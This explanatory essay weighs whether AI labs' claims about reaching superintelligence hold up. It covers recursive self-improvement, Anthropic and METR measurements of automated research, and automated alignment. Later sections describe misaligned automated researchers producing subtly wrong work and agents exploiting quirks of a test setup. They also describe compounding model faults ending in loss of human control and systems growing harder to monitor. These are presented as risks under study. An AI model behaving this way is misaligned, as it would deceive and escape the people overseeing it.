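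Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do, but he doubts that it matters. He suggests that training gives models some of what evolution gave humans, so comparing it with one person's lifetime of learning is misleading. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why people need less data to learn to see and move, since our ancestors relied on those skills for millions of years, but that it less easily explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that their example proves such a method exists.

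The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. People show that efficient learning is possible, but data-hungry methods have since produced important new mathematical proofs, so inefficient learning can achieve a great deal where a computer can check the answers. The disagreement is about tasks where a computer can't check them.

Sutskever has ideas about how to close the gap but wouldn't share them, saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He expected an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, and admitted that SSI's ideas might prove wrong. He also argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used no more than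 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, so even on his account a new idea would still have to be scaled up.

The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. This makes his position harder to test, because rapid progress since then doesn't count against it. The labs' critics could fairly make the same complaint about him as about the labs.

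LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, proposed his alternative in a 2022 paper. It describes AI built around a world model, which is an internal simulation of how things behave. The AI would predict a simplified summary of what happens next instead of every word or pixel, and plan by trying out actions in the simulation. LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long outputs, because even a tiny chance of an irreparable mistake at each token compounds. This argument uses the same arithmetic as the thousand-step project and has the same weakness, since models can detect and correct many of their mistakes. Hassabis rejects the idea that language models are a dead end, and thinks the only question is whether they are a key component of AGI or the whole of it.

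### What "From AGI to ASI" leaves open

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, co-wrote the most detailed written account, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, first published in June 2026 and since revised). *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires a system to match Einstein, falls somewhere between the two. People at the same company can therefore disagree about what AGI still needs simply because they define it differently.

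Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel: further scaling, new basic methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement. Only scaling has enough history to base a forecast on. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, though all three estimates are uncertain and the trends may not last.

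They also see a "relatively broad consensus" that the basic recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and reasoning at run time won't reach even their modest version of AGI. The "missing ingredients" they name include near-unlimited context, continual learning and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. They call these evolutions of present methods, and large research communities are working on them. They think a paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture, is nearly impossible to predict and will probably come only after the evolutions hit a ceiling. Premise 3 covers both evolutions and paradigm shifts, but a lab can plan only for evolutions. It's reasonable to expect researchers to respond to a ceiling, but we can't infer from that how long they would need.

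The seven obstacles they list are:

- Labs may run out of good training data, unless models can generate enough through simulation and practice.
- Money, chips and energy may not grow fast enough to continue scaling.
- Large pretrained neural networks may not be enough for AGI.
- Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- Models trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts.
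- Nobody knows how to score general ability above the human level, so improvement may stall for lack of a reliable signal.
- Governments or the public may deliberately slow the work down.

They think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle. By one estimate they cite, keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. This works only once artificial researchers as good as human ones exist, so it can't help with whatever is needed to build them.

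The obstacle of forming new concepts is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation, but this is an intuition they haven't demonstrated. Current models' mathematical discoveries don't settle the matter, because a system can prove a very hard theorem using concepts that people gave it.

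These lab leaders expect progress to need new ideas as well as compute. They argue that, in theory, a program that searches through every possible hypothesis and plan gets better with more compute, without limit. In practice, the search becomes impossibly large. Chess programs succeed because they are good at selecting which moves to ignore, but the assumptions that make a search manageable can also limit what it finds.

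They do see a possible exception. If individual AIs stopped improving at the human level, a lab could still run millions of them, and a large enough organization of AIs might count as superintelligent. But human organizations benefit from people's different skills, and it is unclear how much near-identical models would gain from working together. Running a million copies may not supply research judgment that each one lacks. This route also requires AGI first, so the missing ingredients would still be needed.

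With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI. They write that reaching ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". They assume throughout that someone solves alignment well enough, which they say is by no means a given.

### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Position | Is the step named? | Is there a mechanism? | Is there a date? | What would make them withdraw it? |
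|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January to October 2026 | One or two breakthroughs needed | Several candidates | In part: self-taught learning joined to language models | AGI in 2028–2029 | Not stated; the Einstein Test defines success only |
| Legg and co-authors, June 2026 | Particular abilities missing | Yes, except for paradigm shifts | Several lines of research | ASI possible within a decade or two | Not stated; they treat the obstacles as open questions |
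| Amodei, February 2026 | Perhaps nothing missing | Continual learning, which may not be needed | Longer context, among other ideas | One to three years as a hunch; 90% within ten | Not stated outright, but he names failure on uncheckable tasks as the main risk |
| Altman, February 2026 | Nothing essential missing | No | No | Early superintelligence in a couple of years | Not stated |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | New research needed | Yes, generalization | Withheld | 5 to 20 years | Not stated, though he says SSI's ideas may fail |
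| Altman, August 2025 | A particular ability missing | Yes, continual learning | No | No | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Nothing essential missing | No | AI improving itself | No | Not stated |
| LeCun, 2022 to 2025 | New research needed | Yes, world models | Yes, published | No firm date | Not stated |
| Altman, January 2025 | Nothing essential missing | No | No | No | Not stated |

The same evidence would affect these arguments differently, so a critic who refutes "the labs' argument" has usually refuted only one lab leader's version of it. Suppose researchers showed that language models can't learn continually, however long their context. Amodei would lose one of his two routes, Hassabis could say that he already counted continual learning among the missing breakthroughs, and LeCun would feel vindicated.

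### From reasoning to continual learning

Over the past three years, the gap that lab leaders talk about has moved from reasoning to long tasks to continual learning. They mostly named a gap before they closed it, which makes this history better evidence that they can close the next one than if they had named each gap only afterward.

In January 2024 Altman told Bill Gates that GPT-4 could reason only in very limited ways and that reasoning might be the most important area for progress. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 eight months later. Inquirer's *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI’s work towards superintelligence* (2025) reports that by January 2025 he was writing that the company had moved on to models capable of complex reasoning. Hassabis still listed reasoning among the missing abilities that month, but AI results in mathematics in 2026 have largely shown that models can reason about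 problems with checkable answers. This counts in OpenAI's favor. Altman's 2024 remark is less impressive as a forecast, because press reports suggest that the company was already testing related methods in late 2023, so he may have known that the gap was closing.

Hassabis's January 2025 list of what was missing also included hierarchical planning, which means breaking a distant goal into smaller steps. Two months later METR published its time horizon, which measures part of this ability on long tasks. Its growth since then suggests that the labs have narrowed the gap a great deal but not closed it. In January 2026 Hassabis said that people spend four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later, and that AI still couldn't plan on that scale.

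Continual learning is still unsolved, so it remains a test of the argument. Hassabis listed long-term memory as missing in January 2025, and by December he was naming continual learning and world models, according to the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*. Genewein and colleagues still call continual learning a large open problem. If Amodei's estimate is right, someone will probably have solved it by February 2028.

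People may find it hard to agree on whether a missing step has been found. Amodei might accept a model with a very long context, whereas Hassabis wants learning that changes the model itself. A gap can also disappear because someone moves the milestone. In August 2025, Altman thought AGI required continual learning, but if we have already passed AGI, as he has also suggested, then continual learning is no longer an obstacle to it.

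The labs also listed memory as missing from the start, not only after they had finished with reasoning. They made faster progress on problems where a computer could check the answers, and the remaining problems may be harder for that reason. The labs have shown that they can identify a gap and then close it, but the gaps they have closed are probably not representative of those that remain.

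## Leaving the last step to AI itself

In one version of premise 4, AI will do the research that finds the missing step, so people don't have to name it. This partly answers Newport's complaint that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, because people would only have to build a good enough AI researcher. The labs have begun to publish measurements of how close they are to building one. Many people who expect AI to find the missing step also hope it will work out how to make superintelligence safe.

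### Good's machine and the research loop

The idea predates the labs by decades. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) further in the 2000s and 2010s, according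 to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. It describes what happens after the missing step, so it can't explain how anyone gets there. The labs need the process to start earlier, with AI that is worse than the best researchers in important ways but still useful to them:

1. AI takes over part of the research work.
2. The same staff get through more experiments.
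3. The experiments produce a better model.
4. The better model takes over more of the work, so the next round is faster or needs fewer people.

Each round can succeed without the rounds getting faster, because research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *k* times as large. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. The loop adds a quarter to the progress that would have happened anyway if *k* is 0.2, and doubles it if *k* is 0.5. If *k* reaches 1 and stays there, the sum has no limit, which is Good's explosion. So evidence that AI helps to build better AI is not enough to show that an explosion is coming.

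### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the most detailed evidence for the loop in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

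Two experiments deserve more attention than the code counts, because they come closer to testing research itself.

In the first, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

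This is an enormous improvement at a real part of the job. But the 52x figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that AI research, or even training a real model, is 52 times faster. Anthropic makes this point in a footnote and prefers the comparison between models. It doesn't say how large a speedup a person could reach in a few weeks instead of a day, so we can't tell how far 52x is beyond human ability. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of this kind in other areas.

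The second experiment tested research judgment. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

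Even when Anthropic chose moments when a person had made a mistake, its best model of late 2025 did no better than a coin toss. Mythos Preview did better, but with 129 cases, each percentage has a sampling error of about eight or nine points either way. The 13-point rise is probably real, but it would be unwise to extrapolate a trend from it.

The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *x* of a researcher's decisions resembled the bad moments and the rest resembled the good ones. Mythos Preview would then win 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) of the time, assuming the 20% figure applies to it. This is more than half only when *x* is above 68%, so the researchers still had better judgment than the model unless they go wrong about two times in three.

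Another problem is that the judge had hindsight about only the researcher's choice. That choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. A better test would carry out both suggestions and compare the results. It would cost much more, though perhaps not too much for a company that wants to know whether its product can replace its researchers. Even so, the 64% is useful in practice, because a model that often suggests a better direction when a person is stuck is worth consulting, even if the person should usually ignore its advice.

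### Does judgment matter if everything else is automatic?

Anthropic itself raised the objection that choosing what to work on may be the most important part of research, and that without it Claude is only a capable assistant. The company gave two replies.

The more cautious reply is that AI can speed up progress even if it never develops good research judgment. Breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. If people only set directions, which is a small share of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before.

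This is a reasonable argument that AI progress will continue and perhaps speed up, but a weaker one that AI will find the missing step. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of present methods from paradigm shifts. If the missing step is an evolution, such as a better kind of memory, trying thousands of variations may well find it. But a paradigm shift belongs to the rare class of ideas that the reply sets aside. Anthropic concedes this a little later, saying that a bottleneck in judgment might take a new idea to overcome, such as a replacement for the transformer.

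The bolder reply is that AI may eventually acquire judgment, as it did the ability to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The next-step experiment is the evidence for this. The precedents are fair, but people could collect plenty of examples of explained jokes. It may take months to find out whether a research direction is good, and few people write down the directions they considered and dropped. Training judgment would therefore be slower and more expensive, though not necessarily impossible.

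Anthropic then described three possible futures.

In the first scenario, the trend stalls and the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, either because more compute and data don't produce judgment or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since every ability it could measure had kept improving. But the objection was that the missing ability is hard to measure, so steady improvement in the measurable ones is weak evidence against that objection.

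In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic thought development was probably heading this way. It expected companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or more, but recognized that the slowest remaining step would limit overall progress. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of compute. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the report, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He describes a system that, when told to "make a better version of yourself", would do so without help.

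Clark's prediction is much clearer than most claims in this debate because it includes an event, a deadline and a probability. But it leaves out how much better the successor must be and how long the job may take, and whether the loop accelerates depends on both. A model that needs a year and a billion dollars to produce a slightly better version of itself would fit Clark's description, but its *k* could be well below 1.

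### The bottleneck arithmetic

The limit on the second future has a name, Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 days stay as they are. The project now takes 19 days, so it goes about 5.3 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by:

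1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

The speedup of the whole project depends on both numbers:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10x faster | That share goes 100x faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Once AI does 90% of research work ten times faster than people, making it a hundred times faster at that work less than doubles the overall pace. Extending the tenfold speedup to nearly all the remaining work would raise the pace just as much. Research judgment therefore matters greatly to the argument, even if it takes up few of a researcher's hours. If people must still do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than 20 times faster, however good AI is at the rest.

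A twentyfold speedup would be extraordinary, but it would also be a ceiling unless the human share of the work kept shrinking. That could happen without AI gaining any judgment, if each human decision came to direct more automated work. Running more experiments can also replace some judgment, because a lab that can try every idea doesn't need to choose well. But experiments need compute, which labs never have enough of. Anthropic reported that its staff were already generating far more ideas than the company could pursue.

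### Is research speeding up?

Observers disagree about what it means that AI does a lot of the work of building AI. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, some take it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see researchers adopting another useful piece of software. IFP, an American policy think tank, concluded that rapid progress toward full automation has empirical support, but that how much this will accelerate AI's capabilities is less well understood.

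The share of work done by AI has grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, the same kind of judge used in the next-step experiment. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and AI did nothing for the rest, research and development as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

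OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post in which the company also announced that it had an automated research intern, describes a similar pattern. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens its agents produced for research. Token counts probably understate the importance of planning, because a one-sentence decision can lead to a week of coding. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a great deal. It expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

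If the loop is working, better models should be arriving faster. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup.

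This is the strongest evidence for the loop so far, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is believable. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

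The doubling also fits the bottleneck arithmetic. If AI made about 56% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double. Staff can therefore be right that parts of their job go ten times faster, even though the company as a whole moves only twice as fast. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. But full RSI would require AI to take over the work that has so far been hardest to automate, and we can't predict when that will happen from a trend measured on the easier work.

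Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the writing rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. So research as a whole hasn't sped up much at DeepMind, even though AI writes most of the code.

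In a Financial Times interview on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the loop runs by itself. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but these were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the pace of releases may be weak evidence of the pace of research.

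Kavukcuoglu's remarks and the October report can both be accurate. AI may have greatly improved particular stages without much affecting the whole process, or its effect may have grown in the weeks between them. The disagreement with METR's findings may also be real, since Anthropic and DeepMind use different models and measure progress differently. People now use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that helps engineers debug code to Good's intelligence explosion, so a lab's report that AI is helping its engineers does not show that such an explosion is near.

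In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop is far too weak to produce runaway progress. Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, partly because real research is harder than benchmarks, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In the simple sum above, this estimate would put *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only about 11% to 25% to the progress from other sources.

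Naam published this on September 27, less than six weeks before METR's assessment, and argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding weakens that argument. If AI were responsible for the whole doubling, *k* would be about 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put it between about 0.2 and 0.7. This comparison is rough because it treats a change in one company's pace as a measure of the entire loop. On these numbers, Naam underestimated the effect but was right that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. The labs would reply that *k* rises as AI takes over more of the work. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and asks for better data.

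### Experience that no data center contains

Even an AI that could do all of a lab's research might lack the data it needs to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute over this. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks AI will probably find a way to learn from far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that had discovered such a method could practice mostly in simulations and would need only a little real experience to check that its skills carried over. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way" around shortages.

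Reed, who thinks many jobs can't be learned without years of deployment, applies the same objection to AI research. It takes experience to design experiments, coordinate dozens of research projects and run huge computing clusters, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed thinks a lab would first need months of recordings, and its first attempt to train on them would fail. Reed expects delays like this to add several years to the takeoff. Reed also expects automated researchers to be worse at inventing new paradigms, which premise 4 needs them to do, than at most other research.

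Trajectory Labs, run by Peter McIntyre, builds practice environments for frontier labs and has faced a small version of this problem. To build exercises that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs people who are very good at writing such instructions, and it can hire only a limited number of them. McIntyre says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

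Davidson's side is stronger on one point, because a lab needs to find a more efficient way of learning only once. Reed's side is more convincing about timing, because some experience takes a fixed amount of time to gather. An AI can't find out how a ten-year research programme turns out any sooner by thinking faster. As Transformer observes, both sides mostly agree that AGI requires new discoveries. Davidson's side expects them within months of AI taking over the research, while Reed's side expects them to take five or twenty years or longer. So they disagree mainly about the words "in time" in premise 4.

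### Asking AI to solve alignment

The same loop could also work on safety. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that RSI will produce new ways of making AI follow human intentions, and the fear that this work won't keep up with AI's other abilities. The hope gives safety-minded people a reason to build automated researchers. Part of OpenAI's case for its own programme is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

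OpenAI had already tried to organize a research team around this idea. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of compute to align more powerful systems. This required a training method that still works when people can't judge the AI's answers, and ways to check the result. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

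The reasoning was sensible. An AI about as capable as a person should be easier to align than a superintelligence, and people can often check a solution they couldn't have found. Thousands of copies could also work at once. But people have to trust the first automated researcher before they can rely on its alignment work. If it is subtly misaligned, it may produce work that looks right but isn't, and alignment has fewer automatic checks than mathematics.

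The project didn't last long enough to test any of this. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get compute. Press reports said that OpenAI had never provided the 20% of compute it had promised. The episode is poor evidence about whether AI can solve alignment, but it suggests that a lab may not commit resources to a safety plan when other projects need the same chips.

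The original four-year deadline would fall in July 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely, with the AI still aligned. It also wrote that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. This is an unusually plain admission from a company that aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but has no target date for solving the safety problem.

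The most encouraging result for the safety version is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It used a problem that the Superalignment team had studied, which is whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than they do. Researchers measure success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

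(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings, recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. This makes the comparison less fair as a test of skill, but if 800 hours of useful alignment research costs $18,000, a lab can afford much more of it.

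The result has serious caveats. Anthropic reported that it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that matter, perhaps because the agents found tricks that suited the small test setup. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents knew exactly what to improve. With a real superintelligence, nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate the ceiling, so a lab could run millions of agents on the problem and still not know whether the score they were improving measured safety.

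Research judgment is at least as important for alignment as for capabilities. An AI with good enough judgment to solve alignment could probably also do much of the work of making AI more capable. An AI that can do capability research is less likely to be able to solve alignment, because capability research has many more tests with clear scores. Someone who expects AI to solve alignment should therefore expect it to accelerate capabilities too, and needs a reason to think the safety work will finish first.

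### If the capability step succeeds and the safety step does not

Finding the last step "in time" is a stricter requirement for safety than for capabilities. If AI finds the missing capability step late, the only consequence is that the labs' forecasts were wrong. But if it finds a reliable alignment method a year after superintelligence arrives, people may no longer be able to use it.

Bottlenecks could make such a gap more likely. Suppose AI can speed up 99% of capability research but only 90% of safety research, because people must check more of the safety work themselves. If AI does its share ten times faster, capability research speeds up 9.2 times and safety research 5.3 times. If AI does its share a hundred times faster, capability research speeds up 50 times and safety research only 9.2 times. Safety research would speed up but still fall further behind capability research. These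 percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking this kind of imbalance, because existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reveal it.

In Anthropic's third future, the small and rare faults of today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. The company also allowed that the models might be aligned and capable enough to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop, but it said that we might be unable to build the tools to tell which was happening. In that case, every visible measure of progress could look excellent. The labs would be right that superintelligence is coming, but Good's condition about keeping the machine under control would not hold.

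The alternative is to stop before the capability step and wait for the safety step. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough, and after the Hugging Face attack it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it tightened security restrictions on its Astra models in August, the computing power they used in the training work it analyzed fell by 59% the following week. But other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Restricting one model can reduce a particular danger without necessarily slowing the company down.

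A pause at one company would also leave its competitors free to continue. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a joint statement that Clark reproduced, the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and other backers said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They warned that society may need a way to gain time, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

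## Why critics call the argument unfalsifiable

The joint statement's claim that the companies "could be close" is compatible with any outcome. It will look prescient if they automate AI research next year, but it won't have been wrong even if they are still trying in 2040. Critics say the whole argument for superintelligence has this defect. They are right about some versions, but not about those that include a date and a clear measure.

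### Claims that no search can refute

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought a scientific claim had to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so a single black swan refutes it. "Unicorns exist" doesn't rule out any observation because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that nobody could see one somewhere else.

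Popper gave a more extreme example in *Conjectures and Refutations*. Suppose someone claims that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Popper thought this was false, but saw that no observation could prove it false. If someone recites a million couplets and the Devil doesn't appear, they have ruled out only those couplets, spoken in that way, at those times and places.

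"Some amount of scale plus some further idea yields superintelligence" has the same form:

There is an amount of compute C and an idea I such that C and I together produce superintelligence.

To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that every idea for the missing step fails at every scale. Suppose the labs try 200 ideas at five scales each and all 1,000 attempts fail. The argument would still not be refuted, because the 201st idea might work, or one of the first 200 might work at a sixth scale.

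The labs have a good reply: success would prove them right. Popper accepted that one appearance of the Devil would verify the claim that reciting certain couplets summons him, and one superintelligence would likewise verify the claim about scale. He also didn't think untestable ideas were meaningless or useless. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun at first made no testable predictions of its own, but astronomers later found ways to test it. The labs' claim may therefore be true even if it is unfalsifiable. But years of failure can't count against it, and the only proof would be the arrival of the superintelligence people are worried about, which would be too late for anyone deciding what to do about it.

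An existence claim becomes testable when somebody says what the missing thing is like. Popper's example was hafnium, element 72. The periodic table implied that it existed, but every search failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Bohr expected it to resemble zirconium, and in 1923 chemists found it in zirconium ore. Most descriptions of AI's missing step do not yet predict what it will be like, although forecasts with dates, such as those from Hassabis and Amodei, are not pure existence claims.

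### Which scaling hypothesis can fail

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make the most careful version of the charge. They argue that the weak scaling hypothesis is falsifiable but the strong one isn't. The weak hypothesis holds that a model's error on new data (its loss) falls as a power law as training compute grows. The strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls.

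The weak hypothesis is easy to test. If labs keep adding compute and the loss stops falling, it is false. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it "empirically uninteresting", because people care about loss only if lower loss brings new abilities.

Even the weak hypothesis is not precise enough. It puts the size of the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.05 for compute, so on a strict reading the best-known scaling law in the field would already refute it. The test for flattening also needs to be more precise. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor, so the loss must eventually level off even if the formula is exactly right. Flattening would count against the formula only if it happened too early. Stating the numbers in advance would easily fix both problems.

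The strong hypothesis depends on what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. A model that only memorized its training text would do badly on new text, so to predict new text well it has to find patterns that summarize a great deal of data. Some researchers think the best summaries amount to a simulation of whatever produced the data, and that the model's abilities come from this simulation. Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. Language models trained on the board game Othello provide some evidence for this, because they build an internal picture of the board that affects their moves. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found little work on whether trained models become simpler in the way the theory requires.

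Critics think the strong hypothesis fails Popper's falsifiability test because unpredictability is part of it. Its proponents expect abilities to appear suddenly, but don't say which abilities or at what level of loss. They can therefore count any new ability as confirmation and explain the lack of one by saying the model wasn't big enough. Cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start with abilities that people are known to have, such as language, and test competing explanations of them.

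Even if an ability is named in advance, a claim that models will gain it can't be tested if nobody can measure it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. IQ scores are meaningful for people because those who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common cause. The models' results lacked this pattern, so their scores were close to meaningless. Tests of whether great apes understand other minds have a similar justification, since apes evolved to cooperate and compete with each other. Nobody has an equivalent justification for tests of language models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin fairly point out that things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer, so the lack of a valid test doesn't show that models lack intelligence.

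These critics propose preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before running an experiment. For AI, this would mean stating which abilities a model should have at a given scale and which tests will show whether it has them. The critics also want each ability scored in several ways because, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, a strict scoring rule can make gradual progress look like a leap.

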